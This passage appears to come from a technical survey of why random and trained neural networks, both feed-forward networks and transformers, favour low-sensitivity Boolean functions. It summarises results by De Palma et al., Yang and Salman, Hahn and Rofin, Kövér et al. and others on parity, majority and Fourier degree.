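A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant offset and applies a fixed activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer has a single unit with no activation function. It outputs a score, and the sign of the score is the network's label.

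De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, analysed such networks on strings of $n$ bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$. They drew every weight and offset independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0. The offsets have variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the weights into a unit have variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of inputs to that unit. If two strings $x$ and $y$ differ in $h$ bits, their overlap is

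$$t=\frac{x\cdot y}{n}=1-\frac{2h}{n},$$

which is 1 for identical strings, 0 for strings that agree on half their bits and $-1$ for opposite strings.

In the first layer, a unit's weighted sum for $x$ is a sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian. Its variance is $\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2$ for every input because every squared bit is 1. The sum for $y$ uses the same weights, and its covariance with the sum for $x$ is $\sigma_w^2t+\sigma_b^2$, which depends on the two inputs only through their overlap $t$.

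A unit in the second layer adds up many terms, one for each unit in the first. Those units have independent weights, so by the central limit theorem the total is close to Gaussian when the layer is wide. The totals for $x$ and $y$ have covariance

$$\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\tau(u)\,\tau(v)]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the activation function and $u$ and $v$ are a first-layer unit's sums for $x$ and $y$. The joint distribution of $u$ and $v$ depends only on $t$, so this covariance does too. The same step then works for the third layer and every later one.

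The scores for all inputs therefore form a Gaussian process, a family of random numbers in which every finite group is jointly Gaussian. When the mean is zero, the covariances determine the whole distribution, as *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) recalls. Write $\phi(x)$ for the score and $Q$ for its variance. Then

$$\mathbb E[\phi(x)\,\phi(y)]=Q\,F(t),\qquad F(1)=1,$$

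and $F(t)$ is the correlation between the scores of two inputs with overlap $t$.

For layers after the first, this description is exact only at infinite width. According to the survey of earlier work in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026), several groups have bounded the error at finite width, and at fixed depth the error tends to zero as the width grows. De Palma and colleagues simulated networks with hidden layers as wide as the input and found good agreement from about 100 input bits upward.

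For ReLU networks without offsets, each hidden layer changes a correlation $t$ into

$$\Psi(t)=\frac{\sqrt{1-t^2}+(\pi-\arccos t)\,t}{\pi}.$$

Two strings that agree on half their bits have correlation 0. One hidden layer raises this to $1/\pi\approx0.32$, and a second raises it to 0.49. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even uncorrelated inputs produce positively correlated activations. De Palma and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks of any depth, the output correlation $F(t)$ is at least the input correlation $t$.

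### The effect of one flipped bit

Flipping one bit lowers the overlap from 1 to $1-2/n$. The change in the score is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance

$$2Q\left(1-F\!\left(1-\tfrac2n\right)\right)\approx\frac{4Q\,F'(1)}{n},$$

where $F'(1)$ is the slope of $F$ at 1. For ReLU networks this slope is at most 1. The score itself is typically about $\sqrt Q$ in size, so a single flip changes it by at most about $2/\sqrt n$ of that. For 100 bits, this is a fifth of the typical score.

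The label changes only when the score crosses zero. Two Gaussian scores with correlation $\rho$ behave like the shadows of one random vector on two lines that meet at an angle of $\arccos\rho$, and their signs differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Putting in $\rho=F(1-2/n)$, and using $\arccos(1-\varepsilon)\approx\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for small $\varepsilon$, gives a flip probability of about $\frac2\pi\sqrt{F'(1)/n}$ per bit. Summing over $n$ bits,

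$$\text{expected average sensitivity}\approx\frac2\pi\sqrt{F'(1)\,n}\;\le\;\frac2\pi\sqrt n .$$

This formula is calculated from De Palma and colleagues' covariance, though they do not state it. Like the covariance, it assumes very wide layers.

| Bits | Random ReLU network, at most | Random truth table | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
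| 10,000 | 64 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A network with no hidden layers and no offsets, which is a vote with random weights, reaches the upper limit. Its average sensitivity on 100 bits is 6.4, and adding two hidden ReLU layers lowers this to 6.1. Majority, a vote with equal weights, averages about 8 on 100 bits, so a typical random ReLU network is slightly less sensitive than majority.

Imbalance alone lowers a function's sensitivity, and it explains part of the low sensitivity of random networks. Two random strings have an overlap near 0, and after two hidden layers their scores have correlation 0.49, so their labels differ about 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a balanced function. A truth table with this much imbalance and no other pattern would have an average sensitivity of about 34 on 100 bits. Imbalance therefore accounts for the drop from 50 to 34, and the remaining drop to 6 comes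 from the network giving similar inputs similar scores.

A network that chooses among more than two actions computes a score for each and picks the action with the highest score. The difference between two independent scores is a Gaussian process with the same correlations, and the choice can change from one action to another only if the difference between their scores changes sign. Three actions form three pairs, so the average sensitivity on 100 bits is at most about 19. A policy that assigns one of three actions to each input at random has an average sensitivity of about 67.

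The number of sensitive bits varies widely between inputs, even though the average is 6. Suppose the score at some input is $z$ times its typical size $\sqrt Q$. In a network with $F'(1)=1$, each flip then changes the label with a probability of about $\Phi(-|z|\sqrt n/2)$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $u$. On 100 bits, an input with $z=1$ almost certainly has no sensitive bits. An input with $z=0.2$ has about 16, and one with a score very close to zero has about 50, as in a random function. De Palma and colleagues searched exhaustively around random inputs to 1,000 random networks. At 100 bits, 38% of the inputs had a single flip that changed the label. The other 62% had no sensitive bits, so the 38% must have about 16 each on average for the overall average to be 6.

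### The nearest input with a different label

The main theorems of De Palma and colleagues concern distance: how many bits must change before the label does? Their first theorem covers the best possible choice of bits. For long strings, the closest string with a different label lies on average at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}}$$

flips away from any given input. In a random truth table that distance is 1.

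The proof calculates the expected number of strings exactly $h$ flips from an input that have a different label. This is the number of strings at that distance, which grows very quickly with $h$, multiplied by the chance that any particular one has a different label, which is tiny for small $h$, roughly $e^{-z^2n/(8h)}$ if $F'(1)=1$. The expected number stays close to zero until $h$ reaches about $\frac{|z|}{2}\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, and beyond that it is exponentially large. Since $|z|$ averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the average distance to the nearest change of label is given by the formula above. For each input, this distance is proportional to the size of its score, and the simulations showed the same relationship.

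The second theorem covers flipping randomly chosen bits of any string one after another, never the same bit twice. The expected number of flips before the label changes grows in proportion to $n$. De Palma and colleagues give a rough argument for the constant of proportionality. If the changes in the score from each flip were independent, their variances would add up, and the total change after $h$ flips would have variance $4hQF'(1)/n$. This equals the variance $Q$ of the score at $h=n/(4F'(1))$, which is at least $n/4$ for ReLU. In simulations, the label changed after about $n/3$ flips on average, compared with 2 for a random classifier.

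They tested both results on random networks with two hidden ReLU layers. To find the nearest input with a different label, they used a greedy search that at each step flipped the bit that moved the score furthest toward zero. They checked this search against exhaustive search on small networks. The measured constant in front of $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ was 0.405, compared with a predicted 0.399.

De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using images reduced to 784 black or white pixels. The networks averaged 98.8% accuracy on test images. On random bit strings, the nearest change of label was still about as far away as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, 4.33 flips. Real images were further from a change. In a related run, correctly classified test images were 10.5 flips away on average and misclassified ones 2.3. So on this task,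 training left random strings about as far from a label change as before and moved real images further from one. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that this need not happen on other tasks. For example, if a network is trained to output the last bit of its input, every input is one flip away from a different label.

### Low average sensitivity and adversarial inputs

Small changes chosen to fool an image classifier can work even when random changes of the same size almost never do. In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) mention a picture that a network correctly and confidently labels a fish until a tiny amount of noise changes the label to dog. The two theorems above predict this, although it seems to contradict low sensitivity.

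A random ReLU network with 784-bit inputs keeps its label for about 260 random bit flips on average, but an adversary who chooses the bits can change the label with a little over 4. Random flips raise the score about as often as they lower it, so their effects largely cancel. An adversary tries all the bits and flips only those that push the score hardest toward zero. The largest of $n$ Gaussian changes is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical one, so the score falls by about $\sqrt{8QF'(1)\ln n/n}$ with each flip and reaches zero after roughly $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ flips, up to a constant factor.

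As inputs get longer, it takes more chosen flips to change the label, but those flips make up a smaller share of the input, falling from 0.55% of the bits for 784 bits to about 0.01% for a million. A network can therefore have low average sensitivity even when almost every input is very close to one with a different label. Maximum sensitivity, a third quantity, is also high here, because about half of all single flips change the label at an input whose score is close to zero.

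### Fourier coefficients and their degree

The same covariance determines the distribution of the Fourier coefficients of a random network's score. Each coefficient $\hat\phi(S)$ is an average of the scores with plus or minus signs attached, and the scores are jointly Gaussian, so each coefficient is Gaussian with mean 0. A theorem in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) implies that the coefficients are independent and that the variance of each one depends only on its degree $|S|$.

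To see why, take two sets $S$ and $T$ and write the second input as $y=x\odot z$, where $z$ has $-1$ in the places where the inputs differ and $\odot$ multiplies bit by bit. The parity of $y$ on $T$ is the parity of $x$ on $T$ times the parity of $z$ on $T$, and the covariance of the scores depends only on the sum of the entries of $z$. The covariance of the two coefficients then splits into two factors. One is the average over $x$ of the parity on $S$ times the parity on $T$, which is 0 unless $S=T$. When $S=T$ the other factor is

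$$\mu_{|S|}=Q\;\mathbb E_z\Big[F\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i z_i\Big)\prod_{i\in S}z_i\Big],$$

which is the same for all sets of the same size because the bits of $z$ are interchangeable. Jointly Gaussian numbers with zero covariance are independent.

For long inputs, the share of the score's variance at degree $k$ tends to the $k$-th coefficient in the power series of $F(t)$ around $t=0$. For two hidden ReLU layers without offsets, the shares calculated from $\Psi$ above are 49% at degree 0 (the constant term), 30% at degree 1, 14% at degree 2 and 7% for all higher degrees together. For 100-bit inputs, there are 100 coefficients of degree 1 and 4,950 of degree 2, so each degree-2 coefficient has about a hundredth of the variance of a degree-1 coefficient.

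For a ReLU network, the average degree of the score, weighted by these shares, is at most 1 however long the input is. The label's average degree on 100 bits is about 6, since average degree equals average sensitivity for labels. The increase comes from taking the sign, which can turn a small change in a score near zero into a change of label.

The preference for low sensitivity makes parity very unlikely. Suppose the sign of the score equals the parity of all $n$ bits, or its opposite, on every input. Then the absolute value of the degree-$n$ coefficient equals the average of $|\phi(x)|$, and no other coefficient can be larger in absolute value. Parity therefore requires the degree-$n$ coefficient to be the largest of all $2^n$ in absolute value. Yang and Salman prove that the variances $\mu_0,\mu_2,\mu_4,\dots$ never increase, and neither do $\mu_1,\mu_3,\mu_5,\dots$. On 100 bits, the variance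 at degree 100 is then at most $2^{-99}Q$, because the coefficients of all $2^{99}$ sets of even size have at least the degree-100 variance. The constant term has variance of about $0.49Q$, so the degree-100 coefficient exceeds it in absolute value, as parity requires, with probability at most about $10^{-15}$.

De Palma and colleagues make the same point without the calculation. They note that parity has a short program but a probability exponentially small in $n$, so their result doesn't favour every function with a short program. They also state, without proof, that every function as insensitive as their theorems describe has low Kolmogorov complexity. For the Nim board, random weights therefore practically never produce the expert's policy, and are far more likely to produce something like the champion's, which ignores nearly all boards.

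The ordering that Yang and Salman prove for all feed-forward networks is weak, because it allows all the variances to be equal, and then the network has no bias toward any function. They repeated the experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues on 7 bits with 10,000 random networks. With ReLU units, one function came up more than 10% of the time. That setting included large offsets, and the constant term held over 80% of the variance, so a typical network was close to constant. When they replaced ReLU with erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, and used large enough weights, no function appeared twice.

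### Lower frequencies first in training

Yang and Salman describe the training of very wide networks with a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which plays the role during training that the covariance plays for random weights. If a network trains on all inputs with small steps, each step multiplies the degree-$k$ Fourier component of its error by $1-2\alpha\lambda_k$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_k$ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that degree. When the input length $n$ is large, $\lambda_k$ is roughly proportional to $n^{-k}$, so each additional degree multiplies the number of training steps needed to learn a component by roughly $n$.

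This kernel gives more weight to high degrees than the random network's covariance does. Yang and Salman tested the difference on 128-bit inputs, with polynomials of various degrees as targets. Except when the target was constant, training all layers worked better than training only the last one, which keeps the random network's bias. So training weakens the bias toward low degrees without removing it. Adding layers also helped with higher-degree targets up to a point, after which more layers made the results worse.

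On continuous inputs, frequency takes the place of degree. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first and the high-frequency waves last. The order was the same even when the amplitude rose with frequency, from 0.1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that the high-frequency waves contributed most of the error.

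They then moved the weights of trained networks a fixed distance in random directions, averaging over 100 directions. The low-frequency parts of the function survived much larger weight changes than the high-frequency parts. This connects trained networks to random ones, because a function that survives larger weight changes occupies a larger region of weight space, and randomly drawn weights are more likely to fall in a larger region.

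For handwritten digits, they added a wave to the target labels as noise and measured performance against the clean labels. Low-frequency noise caused a lasting drop in performance because the network learned it along with the digits. High-frequency noise barely affected the best performance reached during training, because the network learned the digits first and fitted the noise later. Stopping between these two stages, when performance on the clean labels peaked, would have avoided most of the harm. Learning low frequencies first would be a disadvantage if the high-frequency component were what the network needed to learn.

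Rahaman and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. A ReLU network is a continuous function made of linear pieces, and they prove that the strength of its Fourier components falls with frequency $k$ at least as fast as $1/k^2$, and as $1/k^{d+1}$ in almost all directions when there are $d$ inputs. The network's steepest slope and number of pieces limit how strong the high-frequency components can be. Both depend on the weights, which grow only gradually in training, so the network learns high frequencies later. When the data lie on a winding curve inside a larger input space, high frequencies along that curve become easier to learn, since points far apart along the curve can be easy to separate in the larger space. Low frequency, like low sensitivity, therefore depends on how the inputs are represented.

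### Activation functions, depth and weight scale

The formula $\frac2\pi\sqrt{F'(1)\,n}$ depends on the network's design only through $F'(1)$, the slope of the correlation function at 1. For ReLU networks, this slope is at most 1 at every depth and weight scale. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so in a network without offsets, multiplying all the weights by 8 multiplies every score by a positive constant and changes no label.

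With tanh, which squashes every number into the range from $-1$ to 1, the scale of the weights does matter. Large weights push most units to the flat ends of the curve, where their outputs can't grow further, but units near the steep middle still amplify differences between two inputs. De Palma and colleagues note that for some choices of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$, the slope $F'(1)$ of a tanh network grows exponentially with the number of layers. Their theorems still hold as $n$ goes to infinity. But if ten layers each doubled the slope, it would exceed 1,000, and flipping one bit of a 100-bit input would leave the new score almost unrelated to the old one.

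The extreme case is an activation function that outputs only the sign of its input. If two inputs have correlation $\rho$ going into a layer, the formula for the signs of two Gaussians implies that a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the layer's units differ. The correlation going into the next layer is 1 minus twice that fraction. For a single flipped bit out of 100 and very wide layers without offsets, this gives the following averages.

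| Hidden sign layers | Average sensitivity on 100 bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 4 | 40 |

The average approaches 50, the value for a random function. Jonasson and colleagues prove a version of this for long inputs. They flip each bit independently with a small probability and check whether the labels before and after are still correlated. If the depth stays bounded as $n$ grows, random sign networks with independent Gaussian weights are noise stable, which means that small enough noise rarely changes the label. If the depth grows with $n$, however slowly, almost all of these networks are noise sensitive, like parity, which means that the two labels become practically uncorrelated. If the weights into each layer are instead strongly enough correlated with one another, even deep networks are noise stable.

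Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, find similar behaviour in networks whose units send discrete spikes over several time steps. With random weights and large $n$, the label will most likely stay the same when up to about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ input bits are changed, though the guarantee weakens with more time steps. In their experiments, training tended to make the networks more stable.

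Other mathematical classifications separate activation functions similarly. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts random networks with step activations in a fractal class and ReLU networks in a smoother one, and warns that training can change the geometry. In *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024) sort architectures into low-disorder, sparse and high-disorder classes by how their frequencies change with depth. ReLU networks are in the sparse class.

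In the erf networks of Yang and Salman, the preference for low-sensitivity functions can vanish completely. An erf network without offsets is odd: flipping every input bit flips the sign of the score, so all coefficients of even degree are zero. With 32 layers and large weights, the remaining coefficients on 7 bits all had the same variance. Such a random network is equally likely to compute any odd function, and its average sensitivity is 3.5, the same as for a random truth table.

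Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared a broader range of network designs by drawing random weights for each and evaluating the resulting networks on a grid of points. They measured each function's average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how compressible its outputs were. The three measures gave largely consistent results. ReLU networks were simple at every depth and weight scale, with almost no variation between draws. Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, became slightly more complex with depth and larger weights, while networks with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations became much more complex. Width made no difference.

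Several components of modern networks also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, produced some of the lowest complexity levels with every activation function. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even with ReLU. These results concern the complexity of functions of two continuous inputs, so they support the low-sensitivity bias on bit inputs but don't measure sensitivity directly.

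To see whether the preference carries over to training, Teney and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a sum of integers, taken modulo some number $M$, falls in the lower half of its range. The answer alternates faster when $M$ is smaller. Of three versions of the task, ReLU networks solved only the one with the largest $M$. On the other two, they fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three once a multiplier in front of the activation was tuned. The best multiplier was larger for smaller $M$. But some activations failed with every multiplier, so matching the overall level of complexity wasn't enough.

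In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) changed only the weight scale and measured how compressible the functions computed by ten-layer tanh networks were on all 128 seven-bit inputs. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions, while the same change made hardly any difference in ReLU networks. They then trained on 64 of the inputs and tested on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with large weights did much worse because they learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, networks with small or large weights did badly. They estimate that even at the largest scale, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, so a preference that is very large by this measure can still be too weak to help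 much.

A preference for smooth functions is most useful when similar inputs should produce similar outputs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by learning the activation function as a flexible curve, tuned to improve results on held-out data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended near GELU and improved results very little. The gains were larger on tabular data, where a small change in an input such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly, and on modular arithmetic, where one learned activation converged about ten times as fast as ReLU. A single activation learned on 22 arithmetic-like tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU. The improved networks generally computed more complex functions. The search needed data from the same tasks, or closely related ones, so the result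 shows that designers can change the preference, but not that it would disappear without their intervention.

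## Sensitive functions in transformers

A feed-forward network has a fixed input length. A transformer applies the same weights to inputs of any length, so one can fix the weights and follow what the network computes as the input grows. It first turns each bit into a vector and adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the bit's place in the string. Each layer then updates the vector at every position by attention: the position gives a score $a_j$ to each position $j$ and takes an average over all positions, in which position $j$ has the weight

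$$\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_s e^{a_s}}.$$

A small feed-forward network processes the result. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The transformer computes its output, a score, from the vector at the last position.

If the attention scores stay within a fixed range, each of $N$ positions gets a weight of order $1/N$, so flipping one bit shifts the attention average by only about $1/N$. The output of parity, however, must change with every flip. Layer normalisation can magnify the small shift by dividing by a tiny standard deviation $\sigma$, but only if the entries of the vector are almost exactly equal.

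Even if some weight settings make a transformer compute parity, they may be a negligible fraction of all settings, and training may never reach them.

### Weights that compute parity

Hahn (2020) proved that no transformer of fixed depth computes parity at all lengths if each head attends to a single position instead of averaging over positions. Chiang and Cholak (2022) hand-built a two-layer transformer with ordinary averaging attention that computes parity at all lengths. It relies on layer normalisation with $\epsilon=0$ and on a positional encoding that contains $i/n$ for position $i$ in an input of length $n$.

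*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. In a one-layer transformer, each attention head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums, both linear in the input bits. The rest of the computation has a fixed size, so the answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of bounded degree, however long the input is. A theorem of Daniel Kane limits how many single-bit flips can change such a sign on average. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$, while parity has average sensitivity $n$. Random ReLU networks also have average sensitivity of at most order $\sqrt n$, but that limit describes typical weights, while the limit for one-layer transformers holds for all weights. The transformer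 limit is nearly tight, because one layer can compute majority, which has average sensitivity of order $\sqrt n$.

They also built a four-layer transformer for parity that needs neither layer normalisation nor an encoding that depends on the input length. Its last layer concentrates attention on the position whose number equals the number of 1s in the string. If there are six 1s, it attends to position 6, where the positional encoding indicates that 6 is even. This works only when the string has at least one 1 and not too many, so the first layer splits the input into interleaved strings and adds one 1 to each. Because the number of strings is even, the overall parity doesn't change.

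The drawback is that the construction needs very large numbers, since its positional encoding includes $i^{10}$, which is already $10^{20}$ at position 100. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider polynomial growth practical, and it improves on an earlier construction with no known bound, but ordinary training would be unlikely to find such an encoding on its own.

### Steep minima

Chiang and Cholak noticed that a small change to one particular weight in their hand-built transformer raised the error sharply, and they could not find such a solution by training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, showed that small weight changes can sharply raise the error on long inputs in every transformer that computes a function as sensitive as parity.

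They first measure how much layer normalisation magnifies small differences. For each layer, take the largest factor $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ at any position, add 1, and multiply the results over all layers. Call this product the blowup $B(x)$. They prove that

$$C\cdot\mathbb E_x\!\left[B(x)^2\right]\;\ge\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac Hn,$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer and $C$ depends on the size of the weights and encodings. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. As inputs get longer, either the weights or the blowup must grow. For majority and for the function that returns the first bit, the right-hand side doesn't grow. (The four-layer construction gets by without any blowup because its positional encodings make $C$ enormous.)

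A large blowup is fragile. It needs a variance close to zero, and a random nudge to the weights almost always makes the variance larger. Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the mean squared change in the output when all weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. For a transformer with outputs $\pm1$, width $d$ and $L$ layers, with $d>12L$, they prove

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \text{sharpness}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

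The last term is negligible for wide networks. The order of the limits matters because, for any fixed nudge, however small, the output changes substantially once the input is long enough. For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 on every input.

The bound forces steepness only when average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$. Majority's average sensitivity grows like $\sqrt n$, so it doesn't meet this condition. The win/loss function of Nim does if the heaps hold up to 7 counters and the number of heaps grows, because its average sensitivity is then always a quarter of the input length.

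Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first-bit function and the mean of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten training runs for each function and length. They kept only runs that had learned the function almost exactly. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the other three functions. In runs that learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero.

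They also tested whether steepness is related to how a transformer labels inputs it hasn't seen. They drew random functions on 10 bits, trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and had the trained network label the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the difference was larger with less training data. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, using either the original or the completed function's labels, and the completed function had the flatter minimum. We would expect these results if training tends toward flat minima, but the theorem covers only the shape of the loss, not how training moves across it.

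Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies to encoders, in which each position attends to the whole string, when they compute a function with a single output value. They leave open whether it extends to decoders, where each position attends only to earlier ones, as in current language models. They also show that a transformer can avoid the steepness by writing out the parity of each prefix in turn.

### Inputs where no flip matters

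The first-bit function has an average sensitivity of only 1, so a theory based on average sensitivity should predict that it is easy. To compute it, a transformer's last position has to attend to the first. Suppose the first position gets a score 10 higher than every other position. On 100 bits it receives 99.6% of the attention, since $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. On a million bits it receives about 2%, and the other positions dominate the average. To prevent this, the score difference would have to grow like $\log N$, where $N$ is the input length, and fixed weights don't do that unless the positional encoding helps.

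Kövér and colleagues formalized this kind of failure as a theorem about the sensitivity profile of random transformers. They count an output as "yes" only if the score is at least a margin $\xi$, and as "no" only if it is at most $-\xi$. Without a margin, a network could be right at every length while its score shrank toward zero.

With a positive $\epsilon$ in the layer normalisation, the blowup has a fixed upper limit, so flipping one input bit changes the score by at most a constant over $N$. For large $N$, this is less than the gap of $2\xi$ between the scores for the two answers, so no single flip can change the answer. At sufficiently long lengths, a transformer with fixed weights can therefore compute only constant functions. It can't compute majority, for example, because one flip can turn a vote of 51 to 50 into 50 to 51. The number of functions that all weight settings together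 can compute stays below a bound that doesn't depend on $N$, while the number of Boolean functions on $N$ bits is $2^{2^N}$.

Their main theorem concerns $\epsilon=0$, where the blowup has no fixed limit. Draw the weights uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, the transformer has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length $N$, where $D$ is the width and $L$ the number of layers.

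The proof starts from a single input string and a single layer. Shift the layer's last vector of offsets by a random amount of size up to $\rho$. For the standard deviation of the entries to fall below some small $\eta$, the $D$ entries must all land close to one common value. The probability of this is at most

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt D\,\eta}{\rho}\right)^{D-1},$$

which is tiny when $D$ is in the hundreds. Kövér and colleagues set $\eta=N^{-\zeta/(2L)}$, with $\zeta$ just below 1. With high probability, no position in any layer then has a smaller standard deviation, and the blowup over all $L$ layers is at most of order $N^{\zeta/2}$. The bound on the effect of a flip contains the blowup twice, once for the string and once for its neighbour, so a flip changes the score by at most order

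$$N^{\zeta}\cdot\frac1N=N^{\zeta-1}.$$

This goes to zero as $N$ grows. Once it is below $2\xi$, the string has sensitivity 0. The probability that this fails for any of the chosen strings falls fast enough with $N$ that its sum over all lengths is finite. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that failures occur at only finitely many lengths.

For almost every weight setting, a transformer therefore cannot compute a function on long inputs if the function has fewer sensitivity-0 inputs than the formula requires. Parity, the parity of any fixed set of bits, and the first-bit function have no such inputs, while majority has exponentially many. Kövér and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the weights computing majority have positive volume. They don't know whether having many sensitivity-0 inputs makes a function learnable in general.

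A function can pass one of the two tests and fail the other.

| Function on $N$ bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Steep minima forced | Ruled out at long lengths ($\epsilon=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | $N$ | none | yes | yes |
| First bit | 1 | none | no | yes |
| Majority | order $\sqrt N$ | nearly all | no | no |
| Nim win/loss, heaps up to 7 | $N/4$ | half | yes | no |

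The expert's policy on the Nim board with one heap of 2 is parity, so it fails both tests. The champion's rule, an AND, passes both, since no single flip changes its output on any board with at least two singles missing. The optimal move in Nim with heaps of up to 7 counters also has no input of sensitivity 0, if moves are named by what they take. On a won board, at most one of a heap's three bits can turn the board into a lost one, and after flipping either of the others, the old move no longer wins. On a lost board, the three boards reached by flipping one bit of the same heap never share a winning move, so the chosen move can win on at most one of them. Either way, at least two flips per heap change the action. Kövér and colleagues prove their theorem for one-bit outputs, so it doesn't cover a network that names a move, but the policy has no inputs of sensitivity 0, which random transformers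 have in abundance.

### How far the theorem reaches

"Measure zero" here describes weight settings that keep working as the input length grows without bound. At a fixed length, the working settings can have positive volume. If some weights compute the first bit of a 100-bit string with some margin, then all sufficiently close weights do too.

The theorem applies to sufficiently long inputs, but its proof gives no useful estimate of how long they must be. For a transformer with the width and depth of the language model LLaMA 7B ($D=4096$, $L=32$), the formula gives about $N^{59}$ inputs of sensitivity 0. At 100 bits this would be $10^{118}$ inputs, but only about $10^{30}$ strings of that length exist. The formula exceeds the number of strings until about $N=535$, so the theorem cannot apply to a network of this shape at shorter lengths. The threshold may be far higher, because the constant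 in the bound can grow like $e^{4D\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ measures the size of the weights that produce the attention scores. For $D=128$ and $\kappa=1$ this is about $10^{222}$. Such a constant is a worst case, and real transformers show the bias at much shorter lengths, but the theorem cannot explain why a particular network fails on 40 bits.

The result also requires bounded positional encodings, so it doesn't cover the four-layer parity construction, whose encodings are unbounded. The formula gives no guarantee unless the width exceeds about ten times the depth. For Gaussian weights, Kövér and colleagues prove the result only for a variance of $1/(20M)$, where $M$ is the number of weights. With a million weights, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, far below what practitioners use, though Kövér and colleagues expect the result to hold for usual values too.

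Setting $\epsilon=0$ is also unusual, since practical transformers use a small positive value. The result for positive $\epsilon$ is stronger, but with $\epsilon=0.00001$, a common setting, the limit on the blowup is about 317 per layer, or about 100,000 for two layers. Because the blowup enters the bound twice, the bound is vacuous until $N$ is well into the billions.

Kövér and colleagues call the functions that their theorem excludes "provably unlearnable", but the proof covers random weights, and extending it to training takes a further argument. Unlike a procedure that draws weights at random and keeps those that fit the data, gradient descent can end in a region of measure zero. On the loss $(w-1)^2$, for example, it goes to the single point $w=1$ from any starting point. Hahn and Rofin's result gives a reason why gradient descent would have trouble settling in the minima for the excluded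 functions, at least for parity. No such reason exists for the first-bit function, which training finds easily at ordinary lengths.

Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 bits, with 10,000 training examples. Every model trained on the first-bit function or majority learned it perfectly. Input sensitivities clustered at the expected values, which are 1 for the first-bit function and 0 and about 50 for majority. Models trained on parity had more high-sensitivity inputs than untrained ones but did not learn the function. All these models used a small positive $\epsilon$, and in that setting majority must eventually fail, so their success with majority at 100 bits only weakly supports a conjecture about $\epsilon=0$ and unlimited lengths.

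### Sampling random transformers and recurrent networks

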